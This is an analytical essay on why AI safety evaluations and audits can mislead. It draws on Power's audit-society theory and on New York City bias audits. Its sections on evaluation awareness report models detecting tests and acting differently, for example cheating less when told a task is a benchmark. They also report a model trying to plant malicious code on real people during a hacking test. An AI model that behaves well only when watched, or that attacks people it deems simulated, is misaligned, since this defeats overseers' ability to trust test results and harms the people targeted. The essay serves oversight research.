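The 1% upper limit on the failure rate depends on the 300 trials being independent and representative of real use. If they are ten scenarios in thirty different wordings, and the model acts the same way whatever the wording, the evaluator has only ten independent trials and the limit rises to about 26%. If the trials are independent but resemble only nine tenths of real use, the evaluator knows nothing about the remaining tenth, where the model could fail every time. The overall limit is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%, and more trials of the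 same kind would barely lower it.

The model in use may also differ from the one tested. *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by an author with a computer security background, notes that customers can have a model fine-tuned, meaning trained further for their own purposes. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken the model's safety behavior, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

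### When a model recognizes the test

Even when trials match real use in every detail the evaluator thought of, the model may still be able to tell that they are trials. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The forum post compares it to a server that patches its own security holes only during a security scan, and its author knows of no assurance method "built for a system that participates in its own assessment".

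Financial auditors meet something similar, but only as deliberate deception. A warehouse's stock doesn't change by itself when an auditor arrives, so if pallets appear the night before a count, someone moved them to mislead, and the auditor can look for the truck, the paperwork or an employee willing to talk. Auditors can also arrive unannounced or write directly to the bank. A model, however, may respond to signs of a test although nobody at the developer intended it to or knows that it does. There may then be no culprit or false paperwork to find, and the developer may be as badly misled as the public.

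The problem became widely known in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening," during a test for political flattery that they called "somewhat clumsy". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

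A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, or acted on that suspicion. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by the research program MATS and Apollo Research, in which leading models told tests from real use nearly as well as people did but guessed "test" too often. A model that always suspects a test will be right in every test, so the 96% can't show how well Mythos 5.2 tells tests from ordinary use without a matching figure from ordinary use. Other published figures count different things, as the table shows, so they don't form a trend.

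| Figure | Model | Who measured it | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test |
| 43% | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Transcripts in which internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice |
| 96% | Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | UK AISI | Runs in which the model considered whether it was under evaluation |

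The first figure comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, and the second from cheema's (2026) post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The 43% is arguably the most worrying of the three because it refers to awareness that seems to have influenced what the model did. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 32% on the same measure.

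A model can register that it is being tested without saying so. For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from prompts like those models receive in real use. At the best layer of each model, it scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced test awareness too often for the results to be reliable. Similarly, an accountant who can't get enough evidence disclaims an opinion.

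*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how a model's behavior changes when it is told it is being tested. The task had an easy way to cheat, and some runs began with an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and chose the added line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work. If the result holds up, an obvious test would measure about a fifth of Fable 5.2's real cheating rate.

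Even evaluators can disagree about what test results show. In October 2026, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* reported that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 more aggressive than the newer models they tested, but disagreed on whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognized the tests. The test scores fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for users.

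Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly in a test because it has worked out that a simulation has no consequences. That doesn't seem to excuse what happened in July 2026, when Mythos 5, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, tried to plant malicious code on real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. So the asymmetry between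 bounds extends to behavior, and a failure in testing deserves more weight than a clean run.

The obvious remedy is a surprise audit. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Real use after release would provide such samples, and the Institute for Security and Technology also wants to rely less on pre-release tests and more on gradual release and live monitoring. But Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist, objected that random samples of use don't reveal problems before they happen. Monitoring is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's December post, finds that many of the properties that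 let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### An experiment on who is asking

Steinhardt leads Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab that published a controlled experiment on a related kind of awareness in August 2026. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model appeared to be working for. Coding assistants often have information about who the user is, because the software puts the user's email address into the text the model reads.

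The researchers created profiles for 280 users in four groups of 70. The first group had the names of well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers. The second had invented names with the same employers, so the researchers could separate the effect of a famous name from that of a famous company. The third group was celebrities from outside AI, and the fourth was invented ordinary Americans, as the baseline. The researchers paired each profile with about 100 items from each of four tasks. The model predicted its own conduct in a dilemma, estimated its chance of solving a hard exam question, graded an assistant's answer, and responded to a borderline harmful request.

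When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving the exam questions. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Invented employees of the same organizations produced smaller shifts in the same direction. The average shifts are tiny, though statistically clear, but some names produced larger ones. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5.0 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. When the user was Emily Bender, a linguist known for her criticism of AI, it was 14 points more likely to do so. These shifts reflect how the model responds to a name, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment.

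They then compared Askell's profile with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. With her name, 22 of the 24 models were less confident, 16 of them significantly so, and none was significantly more confident. Written reasoning rarely revealed the effect. In the main experiment, Claude mentioned being in an evaluation in 1.5% of trials and mentioned recognizing the user in 0.84%. Older models had done this much more often. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, referred to the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces.

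The study varied the identity of the user, so it doesn't show that models behave differently in tests than in real use. The researchers mostly measured models' statements about themselves in response to fixed prompts, rather than their performance on important work, and the rate of outright refusals hardly changed. They scaled up only the tasks that showed an effect in a pilot, so the averages probably overstate what a random selection of tasks would show. When they repeated the experiment on GLM-5.2, safety researchers again dominated the top ten, but different names produced the largest shifts, and Askell fell from first place to 45th.

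Even so, the result matters for testing. Evaluators usually fill their scenarios with invented people and companies, and Zhong and colleagues warn that such tests may miss behavior that depends on real identities. The result also suggests that a safety researcher who tests a model under their own name could change what they are measuring. For now the change would be a point or two on average, too small to overturn most conclusions. But it would be hard to correct for, because its size and direction vary with the name and the model.

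### Standards that ask too little

Much of the trouble so far lies in the reasonableness gap, since no one can rule out a capability by testing or be certain that a model hasn't recognized the test. Other expectations are reasonable but go unmet because no rule requires anyone to meet them. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Government testing before release is also largely voluntary. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, which set up a voluntary framework for the US government to test frontier models. In Britain, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released the model without sending it to the institute, the first time the company had done so.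 In Porter's terms this is probably a case of deficient standards, because a company that skips a voluntary test has broken no rule.

The rules that do exist leave a lot open. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires "state-of-the-art model evaluations", but the state of the art is weak. A review of 445 AI evaluations, described in Transformer, found that papers often failed to define their concepts, scored results poorly and claimed more than their evidence supported. In July 2025 UK AISI researchers made similar criticisms of tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers or users. They found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and had no control condition, so a model that was only following instructions could appear to be scheming. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the blackmail study, replied that the criticisms apply only to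 some papers, which the critics had acknowledged.

*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most regulations and governance frameworks also lack guidance on how to report an evaluation rigorously. Lam and colleagues observe that most algorithm auditors publish neither their outcomes nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. Under Porter's test, it would almost certainly be reasonable to require evaluators to state how many trials they ran, which tools they used, and what result would have changed their conclusion. Evaluators already have this information, and publishing it would take little effort and do little harm, except where the details would help an attacker.

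### Developers' reports on their own tests

A developer that tells the public its model isn't dangerously capable takes on a burden of proof that it could at least try to meet. The essay *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* argues that a reader should be able to follow each step from the task to the result, then to a threshold, any safeguards, and finally a judgment about the remaining risk. The reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic issued with their main models in the first half of 2025 mostly left out the step from result to threshold.

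OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, yet it placed o3 below its high-risk threshold without explaining which result would have put it above the threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area from open-ended probing, for which it gave no results, and six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below its thresholds for biological weapons but mostly didn't explain what those thresholds meant. The evidence was stronger for DeepMind's hacking tests, where the scores were low enough to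 fit its conclusion, although it didn't say what score would have changed it.

The companies also seem to have got lower scores from their models than others could. Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on one set of AI research tasks. The evaluation group METR had already got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks, and the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability and later revised it to about 0.72 because it had decided to count several attempts instead of one.

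Whether these faults count as deficient standards or deficient performance depends on what the companies had promised. No law at the time required them to explain their thresholds, which points to deficient standards. But each had published a framework that committed it to check for dangerous capabilities and act if it found them. A test that understates a model's ability falls short of that commitment, even if the company reports the score accurately.

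Some developers have changed their practice. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not shown that it was. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology while saying it lacked definitive evidence. This reasoning keeps lower bounds distinct from upper bounds, since a failure to prove danger no longer counts as proof of safety. The case for safety then depends on the safeguards, and testing them has the same limit, because one successful attack proves that a safeguard has a hole but a hundred failed attacks don't prove that it has none.

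Anthropic has since begun publishing risk reports, but the step between result and conclusion is still missing. In November 2026, cheema credited the company with a real effort to measure test awareness in Mythos 5.2, but found that its system card gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of that awareness's effect on the model's behavior. Without such an estimate, a reader who learns that 43% of the transcripts were affected can't tell whether to trust the other safety results less, or by how much.

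## Michael Power's account of audit as ritual

Porter would probably class a developer's missing explanation as a deficient standard, which a better rule could fix. Michael Power asked why gaps like this persist. Auditing spread quickly in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, although many people, including auditors, knew it delivered less than it seemed to promise. Power concluded that vagueness about what an audit assures helps auditing spread.

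Power worked in an audit firm before becoming an academic. He set out the argument in 1994 in *The Audit Explosion*, a pamphlet for the London think tank Demos, and in a book chapter called "The Audit Society". He developed it in a 1996 paper, "Making Things Auditable", and in the book *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997). He returned to it in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), a paper on how auditing takes hold inside an organization.

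### How auditing spreads

Power noticed that people in Britain had begun to speak of environmental audits, medical audits, data audits and many other kinds. He attributed this growth largely to changes under Margaret Thatcher's governments, which gave managers of hospitals, schools and other public services more freedom. Ministers still had to answer for the money but could not supervise everything directly, and auditing let them delegate while still looking in control. Power called auditing "the shadow of hierarchy", a phrase that Maltby (2007) quotes in *There is no such thing as audit society*.

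The demand for audits had no natural limit, because it came from ideals such as transparency and accountability, and people can ask for more transparency about anything. But the number of people able to judge the work itself was limited. An inspector with medical training can judge a surgery by watching it. An auditor usually can't, so the auditor checks whether the hospital has a system for reviewing its surgeons and whether that system runs as described, which Power called the "control of control".

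Financial auditors have a good reason to examine an organization's controls. Under the audit risk formula, strong controls leave fewer misstatements for the auditor to find. But financial auditors also test some of the figures directly. If auditors apply the method to nursing or teaching without such testing, their conclusion depends entirely on the organization's own controls.

An auditor can check a system only if it leaves records, so an organization that expects an audit has to produce them. Power called this making things auditable, and one of his examples was the value of brands. In the late 1980s several British companies began to put their brands on their balance sheets. Brands that were not for sale had no market price, so consultants developed valuation methods with documented steps, and auditors could check that a valuation had followed them. Brand values became auditable because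 enough of the right people accepted a procedure, although the true values were no easier to know than before.

The auditor then signs an opinion, and readers take comfort from it, although most never see the work behind it and few could judge it. In a passage that Maltby quotes, Power called the expectation gap a "political resource", whereas accountants had treated it as an embarrassment. Auditors can charge fees that match the public's high expectations, and regulators can use the same expectations to make their supervision look strong. Porter's remedies assume that somebody able to close the gap wants to close it, but on Power's account the people best placed to do so gain by leaving it open.

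Power observed that when an audited company collapses, people usually blame the particular auditor or the particular rules and ask for more auditing, rather than trusting audits less. The value of auditing in general is hard to disprove, because outsiders can't see the auditor's work and nobody knows what would have happened without it. Germany's reforms after Wirecard fit this pattern well, because they assume that a better-behaved auditor would solve the problem. The United States reacted to the collapse of Enron and WorldCom with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made companies report on their internal controls. According to Power, companies and their advisers then documented those controls in far more detail than the law required.

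Power didn't want to abolish checking. In the Demos pamphlet he compared two styles of holding people to account. In one, outside experts apply a few numerical measures after the event, while in the other, people close to the work use several kinds of evidence, talk to those they are judging and trust them to some extent. He thought Britain had moved much too far toward the numerical style, and that auditing had come to look like the only way to be accountable.

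### Decoupling and colonization

In *The Audit Society*, Power described two opposite ways an audit can fail an organization. One is decoupling, in which the organization keeps the audit away from its core work. A hospital might set up an office that writes policies, collects forms and meets the auditors, while the surgeons operate as they always have. The auditors find complete records and the public is reassured, but the audit has no effect on the patients.

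Colonization is the opposite: the demands of auditing reshape the core work. Doctors see more of the patients whose treatment counts toward a target, and teachers drop lessons that leave nothing to show an inspector. Power was concerned about the lost time and also about how people's outlook changes. Staff who spend years working toward a measure may come to believe that it captures what good work is.

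Reformers can easily worsen one failure while trying to fix the other. The natural remedy for decoupling is to check more closely and ask for more evidence, but if staff already distort their work to fit the evidence, closer checking will distort it further. Both failures can produce complete files, so an outsider who sees only the records can't tell them apart.

Organizational researchers now also use "decoupling" for the separation of a practice from its goal, as when a hospital follows its procedures but they don't make patients healthier. Power takes the term "means-ends decoupling" from the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, and he describes the audit society as a very large-scale case of it. This kind of decoupling is harder to detect than policies that staff ignore, because an auditor who checks whether staff follow the procedure will correctly find that they do.

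### What Power means by "ritual"

The subtitle of Power's book is *Rituals of Verification*. In the sociology he drew on, "ritual" has a more exact meaning, though readers sometimes take the subtitle to mean that audits are fake.

One of Power's sources was a 1977 paper by the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, "Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony". They argued that organizations adopt many of their departments, procedures and job titles because society regards these as the proper way to run things. These structures bring legitimacy, and with it money and a better chance of survival, even if they add nothing to efficiency. In one of their examples, a bus company must serve its required routes whether or not many passengers ride. Such structures often get in the way of daily work, so organizations keep them separate from it, avoid close inspection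 and rely on everybody's good faith. Meyer and Rowan called these structures "myths" because people accept them without testing them, though a myth in this sense could be true.

Brian Pentland, an organization scholar, watched audit teams at work for his 1993 paper "Getting Comfortable with the Numbers" and noticed how much they talked about comfort. A junior auditor performs a test, writes it up and signs the sheet. A senior auditor reviews the sheet and signs it, and the file moves up until a partner signs the opinion. The partner may never have seen the client's warehouse, but feels able to sign because the people below did their work properly and were comfortable with the result. Calculation alone could not produce that confidence, because every test leaves some doubt that somebody has to decide to accept.

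Taken together, these accounts suggest that a ritual is a repeated performance in a prescribed form that changes the standing of something when the right people carry it out correctly. The partner's signature turns management's figures into audited accounts, which a bank will lend against, whether or not the auditors looked in the right place. In the 1994 chapter, as Maltby quotes it, Power wrote that auditing lets newly perceived dangers be "ritually purified" and fitted into existing ways of managing.

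A ritual can still have real effects. The oath a witness takes in court can't detect a lie, but it makes lying a crime, and it may remind an honest but careless witness to be careful. An audit might similarly deter a manager who doesn't know what the auditors will test, or force a company to keep records that later matter in a lawsuit. So calling an audit a ritual leaves open whether it also finds errors, which depends on its tests.

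### How critics become participants

Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to keep inspection at a distance, but Power saw people go along with audits they disliked and even expand them. His book described this without a detailed mechanism. The 2019 paper supplies one based on the audit trail, the chain of documents that lets an auditor trace a figure in the accounts back to the transaction behind it.

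Producing an account of performance takes two steps. First, people turn their work into what Power calls primary traces, such as a ticked box, a completed questionnaire or an entry in a log. A trace has to simplify the work and take a standard form so that the organization can add it to other traces. Second, the organization adds up the traces into reports, metrics and sometimes rankings. In Power's view, a trace always redescribes an action for a particular purpose, so it is never simply a record of what happened.

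Repeating these steps changes the people who perform them, in three stages:

- At first they comply because a regulator or employer makes them. They think the measure is crude, say so, and may tick the boxes without doing what the boxes describe.
- Once the work becomes routine, they spend more time on the measure and open resistance becomes tiring and perhaps risky for their careers. They still criticize it, but now they want to improve it.
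- Eventually they treat the numbers as plain facts about their performance. They produce the records without being told to and carry the method to new areas.

Power explains the movement by a push, which is people's resistance to a crude picture of their work, and a pull, which is the attraction of seeing their performance stated in a form that others recognize. He reminds academic readers how pleased they are when others cite their work, whatever they think of citation counts.

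Power's main illustration is a university researcher who receives an email from a chief executive saying that her research helped him improve his company. She is proud of it, but it is only an email. Then the government requires universities to report the effects of their research outside academia, and her dean urges her to use the email as evidence. She finds the exercise crude, but her case study gets the top score. The dean congratulates her and receives a bonus, and colleagues start asking her for advice. By the end she is asking companies for such emails and editing them for inspection.

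The speed of the change depends on four conditions. It is faster if the records grow out of existing work, as with airline pilots, who usually design their own checklists and for whom ticking an item is both part of controlling the aircraft and a record of doing so. It is also faster if people already rate hotels and restaurants in private life. Fear of blame speeds it up too, because people keep records "just in case". Finally, it is faster if the organization has influential specialists. Power contrasts risk managers, whose influence grew with new rules on company governance, with diversity officers who run half a day of training a year and can show only attendance certificates.

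Power's view of auditing had softened by this point. He speaks of "values at risk", whereas critics of auditing had said that it destroyed values. He argues that a value such as sustainability has little force inside a company until somebody turns it into a routine that people perform and report on, even though the routine may distort the value. His example is again Sarbanes-Oxley. Companies turned it into box-ticking, but it eventually got people outside the accounting department to notice and discuss internal controls.

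The story of the researcher is persuasive, but Power calls it "stylized but not entirely fictional" and offers his claims about the four conditions as hypotheses for others to test. He also concedes that people probably never stop criticizing as completely as the last stage implies. He finds it difficult to imagine a setting in which all four conditions are absent, and takes this as support for the theory. But this counts against the theory, because if almost every workplace satisfies the conditions to some extent, it will be hard to find a case that could show the theory to be wrong.

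### Does the audit society exist?

The most common complaint about Power's work is that he never defined exactly what he counted as an audit. In *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit*, Humphrey and Owen (2000) questioned his definition, his explanation of why auditing grew, and his account of how it relates to performance measurement. They also saw more room than he did for auditing to play a positive role. Power's theory mostly explains how audits comfort people, so it is little help to those who, like Humphrey, want auditors to detect more fraud.

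Maltby is much harsher. In 1994 Power had declined to define audit, saying that how people use the idea matters more than what audits "really" are. She replies that on these terms a personal trainer's "audit" of a client's muscles and a school project in which Scottish children audit their lunches are both evidence for the audit society. Power can fairly answer that he was studying the prestige of an idea, and that people borrow its name because it has prestige. But then the spread of the word can't also show that organizations are checked more than before, and much of the book's persuasiveness comes from the impression that they are.

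She also thinks he gets the history wrong. Power treats financial auditing as the model that other kinds of audit copied, but officials were auditing the accounts of the Exchequer, the English treasury, in the twelfth century, long before companies had outside shareholders. The purpose of an audit also depended on who wanted it. In the cotton companies of nineteenth-century Oldham, each shareholder had one vote, some shareholders served as amateur auditors, and the local newspapers printed the accounts. Later, large investors bought out the small ones, changed the rule to one vote per share, and relied more on inside knowledge than on audits. Auditing in Oldham grew and shrank with the balance of power among the owners, which doesn't fit well with an account in which auditing only expands.

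The evidence for an "explosion" was thin as well. Maltby cites a 2004 study of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues, which found that the role of audit had not increased dramatically and had even declined. They suggested that the thesis was a case of "selection on the dependent variable", or choosing cases because they show the effect one wants to explain. Researchers who looked only at universities and hospitals facing many new audits would find an explosion. Cumming's (2014) thesis on Scotland's health service, *‘The Audit Society’ in action*, has a similar problem. It assumes that performance assessment there is evidence of Power's audit society, so it can illustrate the theory but can hardly test it. Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000), in *In Search of the Audit Society*, looked for the phenomenon in British health care, policing and schools and found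 what Power later reported as an audit "mess".

Maltby's last objection is that Power left out the investors, employees and customers who would benefit from audits that worked, some of whom campaign for them. Even an audit that a company pays for can embarrass it. In 1997, an audit that Nike had commissioned from Ernst & Young disclosed lethal dangers to workers in Vietnam. Maltby suspects that professors, doctors and civil servants liked Power's thesis because they resented having to account for themselves. That is a guess about motives and wouldn't make the thesis false, but she is right that Power wrote mostly from the point of view of the people under audit.

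In *The audit society* (2000), an essay subtitled "second thoughts", Power conceded that many of his claims needed more evidence, especially evidence that the audit explosion extended beyond Britain. He added that the word "audit" might already be losing importance, but that his arguments applied to other kinds of monitoring. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he names three weaknesses that critics had found: the focus on Britain, the selective choice of cases and the lack of a mechanism. He presents the audit trail model as the answer. The model does supply a mechanism, but it can't show how common the effect is, so the doubts about Britain and the choice of cases remain.

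Readers can therefore reject the audit society as a description of modern life and still accept the narrower claim that a check can survive and grow for reasons that have little to do with what it finds. Some clear cases are enough to support that claim, and it can be examined one organization at a time.

### Power's theory and AI

Power has extended his theory to digital technology. In the 2019 paper, he wondered whether big data, which lets analysts relate any trace to any other, would make conventional accounts of performance redundant. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) called for research on how the thesis should change as accounting, security and surveillance merge.

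People who study algorithmic audits have raised similar concerns from a practical angle. In 2022 Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, writing for the German Marshall Fund, warned of "audit washing", in which an inadequate audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. They concluded that audits without clear standards could excuse the harms they were supposed to reduce. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues proposed that companies audit their own AI systems in stages, each of which produces documents for the next. In Power's terms these documents would be primary traces, although the proposal was meant to make a company's decisions easier to question. Lam and colleagues named comfort as the public function of their bias audits and regard it as a service, whereas Power worried about comfort that goes beyond the evidence.

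Power's theory can be applied to Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, though this application is an inference. The policy described dangerous capabilities in advance and required stricter safeguards for any model that reached one of them, or that the company could not show fell short of it. A model would cross one threshold if it could significantly help people with only basic technical training to make or obtain a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon and use it.

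| Step | What an outsider could check from the records | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The policy names a danger and carries a date | Dangers with no threshold, and how much help counts as "significant" |
| Evaluation | Scores, the scoring guide and the number of participants | What a determined group could do over months, and abilities the testers failed to draw out |
| Report on the results | The report exists, cites the tests and reaches a conclusion | Tests that nobody ran, and doubts that staff never wrote down |
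| Sign-off | Names, dates and approvals | Commercial pressure, and whether anyone could really have said no |
| Release | The safeguards that the company switched on | Misuse that nobody detects, and changes that customers make to the model |

In one of the evaluations, volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The evaluators scored each plan, averaged the scores for each group, and divided one average by the other to get a ratio of about 2.5. This is what Power describes as producing an account from primary traces. An outsider with the records could recompute the ratio, but couldn't tell from them whether a good score on a written plan predicts success in a laboratory, where much depends on skills that people can't learn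 from text.

The written threshold also influences what the company looks for. Biological risk is relatively easy to make auditable, because experts can write questions and grade the answers. It is much harder to design a test for whether people will gradually hand over decisions to AI systems they no longer understand. A framework built from thresholds and scores will tend to cover the first kind of danger well and leave out the second. If researchers then chose their topics by what fits the framework, that would be a mild form of colonization.

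Anthropic's staff compiled the results in an internal Capability Report, as the policy called it, which served much the same purpose as the company's published risk reports do now. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was below the threshold. Pentland's description of the audit file fits this stage closely. Testers are comfortable with a score, the staff who write the report are comfortable with the testers, and the executives sign largely because others are comfortable. But unlike an audit partner, who is an outsider with a professional license to lose, the chief executive is approving a product that the company wants to sell.

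The sign-off for Opus 4 did not clear the model, so Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, including filters that sometimes block harmless requests. The procedure burdened the company and changed what users got. This is hard to reconcile with pure decoupling, in which the paperwork would not have affected the product. It fits Power's later view better, since a written threshold gave a vague concern about weapons enough weight inside the company to affect a release. It is only one case, though, and the company chose both the threshold and the safeguards that would satisfy it.

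The four conditions that Power thinks speed up the growth of auditing all seem to hold at the leading AI developers. Their engineers score models on benchmarks every day, so a safety evaluation feels like ordinary work, and many of them surely rate things outside work too, such as restaurants. The companies have reason to fear blame from courts and the press. They employ evaluation and policy specialists whose standing depends on the framework. If Power is right, these companies will sincerely produce more safety documentation than the rules require, so the length of a system card is weak evidence of how hard anyone looked for problems.

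## Audits that meet the rules without testing what matters

A company with extensive safety files may be ignoring its own procedures, or it may be following procedures that do little for safety. In their 2012 paper "From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk", Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell called the first problem policy-practice decoupling, which is close to Power's original sense of decoupling, and the second means-ends decoupling. They expected means-ends decoupling to become more common as demands for accountability grew, because outside scrutiny makes it hard to ignore a rule outright.

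An observer who suspects policy-practice decoupling can compare the written rule with what people do. If a hospital requires surgeons to go through a checklist before operating, someone can stand in the operating room and count how often they do it. The hospital's records are weaker evidence, because staff can tick the boxes afterwards.

Detecting means-ends decoupling requires a measure of the goal that doesn't come from the procedure, such as infection rates in hospitals with and without the checklist. If nobody has such a measure, an observer can ask whether a dangerous hospital would produce the same paperwork as a safe one. If it would, the paperwork can't help anyone tell them apart.

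Researchers have found signs of both faults in two audit regimes for narrow kinds of software: New York City's law on hiring tools and an American standard for programs that interpret DNA.

### The arithmetic of a bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers from screening job applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023.

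The auditor first works out a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. Then

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1.0 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of those categories with sex. The required calculations don't cover age or disability.

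Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city tells employers in its guidance that the law does not require any specific action based on an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool, and comply with Local Law 144.

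Many tools give applicants a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, and divides as before. But employers set their own cutoffs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, 50 of each score above the median, and the employer interviews only the top 20 people, of whom 18 are men. The audit gives women an impact ratio of 1.0. At the employer's cutoff, 18% of the men and 2% of the women advance, which is a ratio of 0.11. The auditor has followed the rule, but the summary would not show the disparity.

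### Inside the published audits

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, but the team published its data so that others can check the results.

Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the city allows when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit. The city has not defined that phrase or set any requirements for test data. In some audits, the scores of made-up applicants came from a random number generator. With enough random scores, about half of every group lands above the median, so the impact ratios come out near 1 whatever the hiring tool does, even if it scores every woman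 below every man.

Real records were often incomplete. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation leaves these people out. If 25 more people of unknown sex had applied in the example of the 100 men and 100 women, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 125 = 0.32 and their impact ratio 0.64. If all were women whom the tool advanced, the ratio would be 1.04. Under such extreme assumptions, Gerchick and colleagues found, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure was 28%. The city forbids auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex with software, which prevents wrong guesses but leaves the data incomplete.

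Employers may also share an audit that pools data from several companies using the same tool. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer whose website they were on.

Even so, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The researchers also found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits. The city's formula rules out such ratios, but they appeared because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Auditors applied the formula inconsistently even though it is about as precise as an audit rule gets.

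Claims about the audits went well beyond these calculations. When the law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. This is the kind of expectation gap that Porter described in finance, but here some of the people who sold or performed the audits encouraged it.

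### Null compliance

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, they searched for material from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

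Wright and colleagues do not conclude that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgment. Each employer decides whether this describes its hiring, and two companies with identical software can honestly reach opposite answers.

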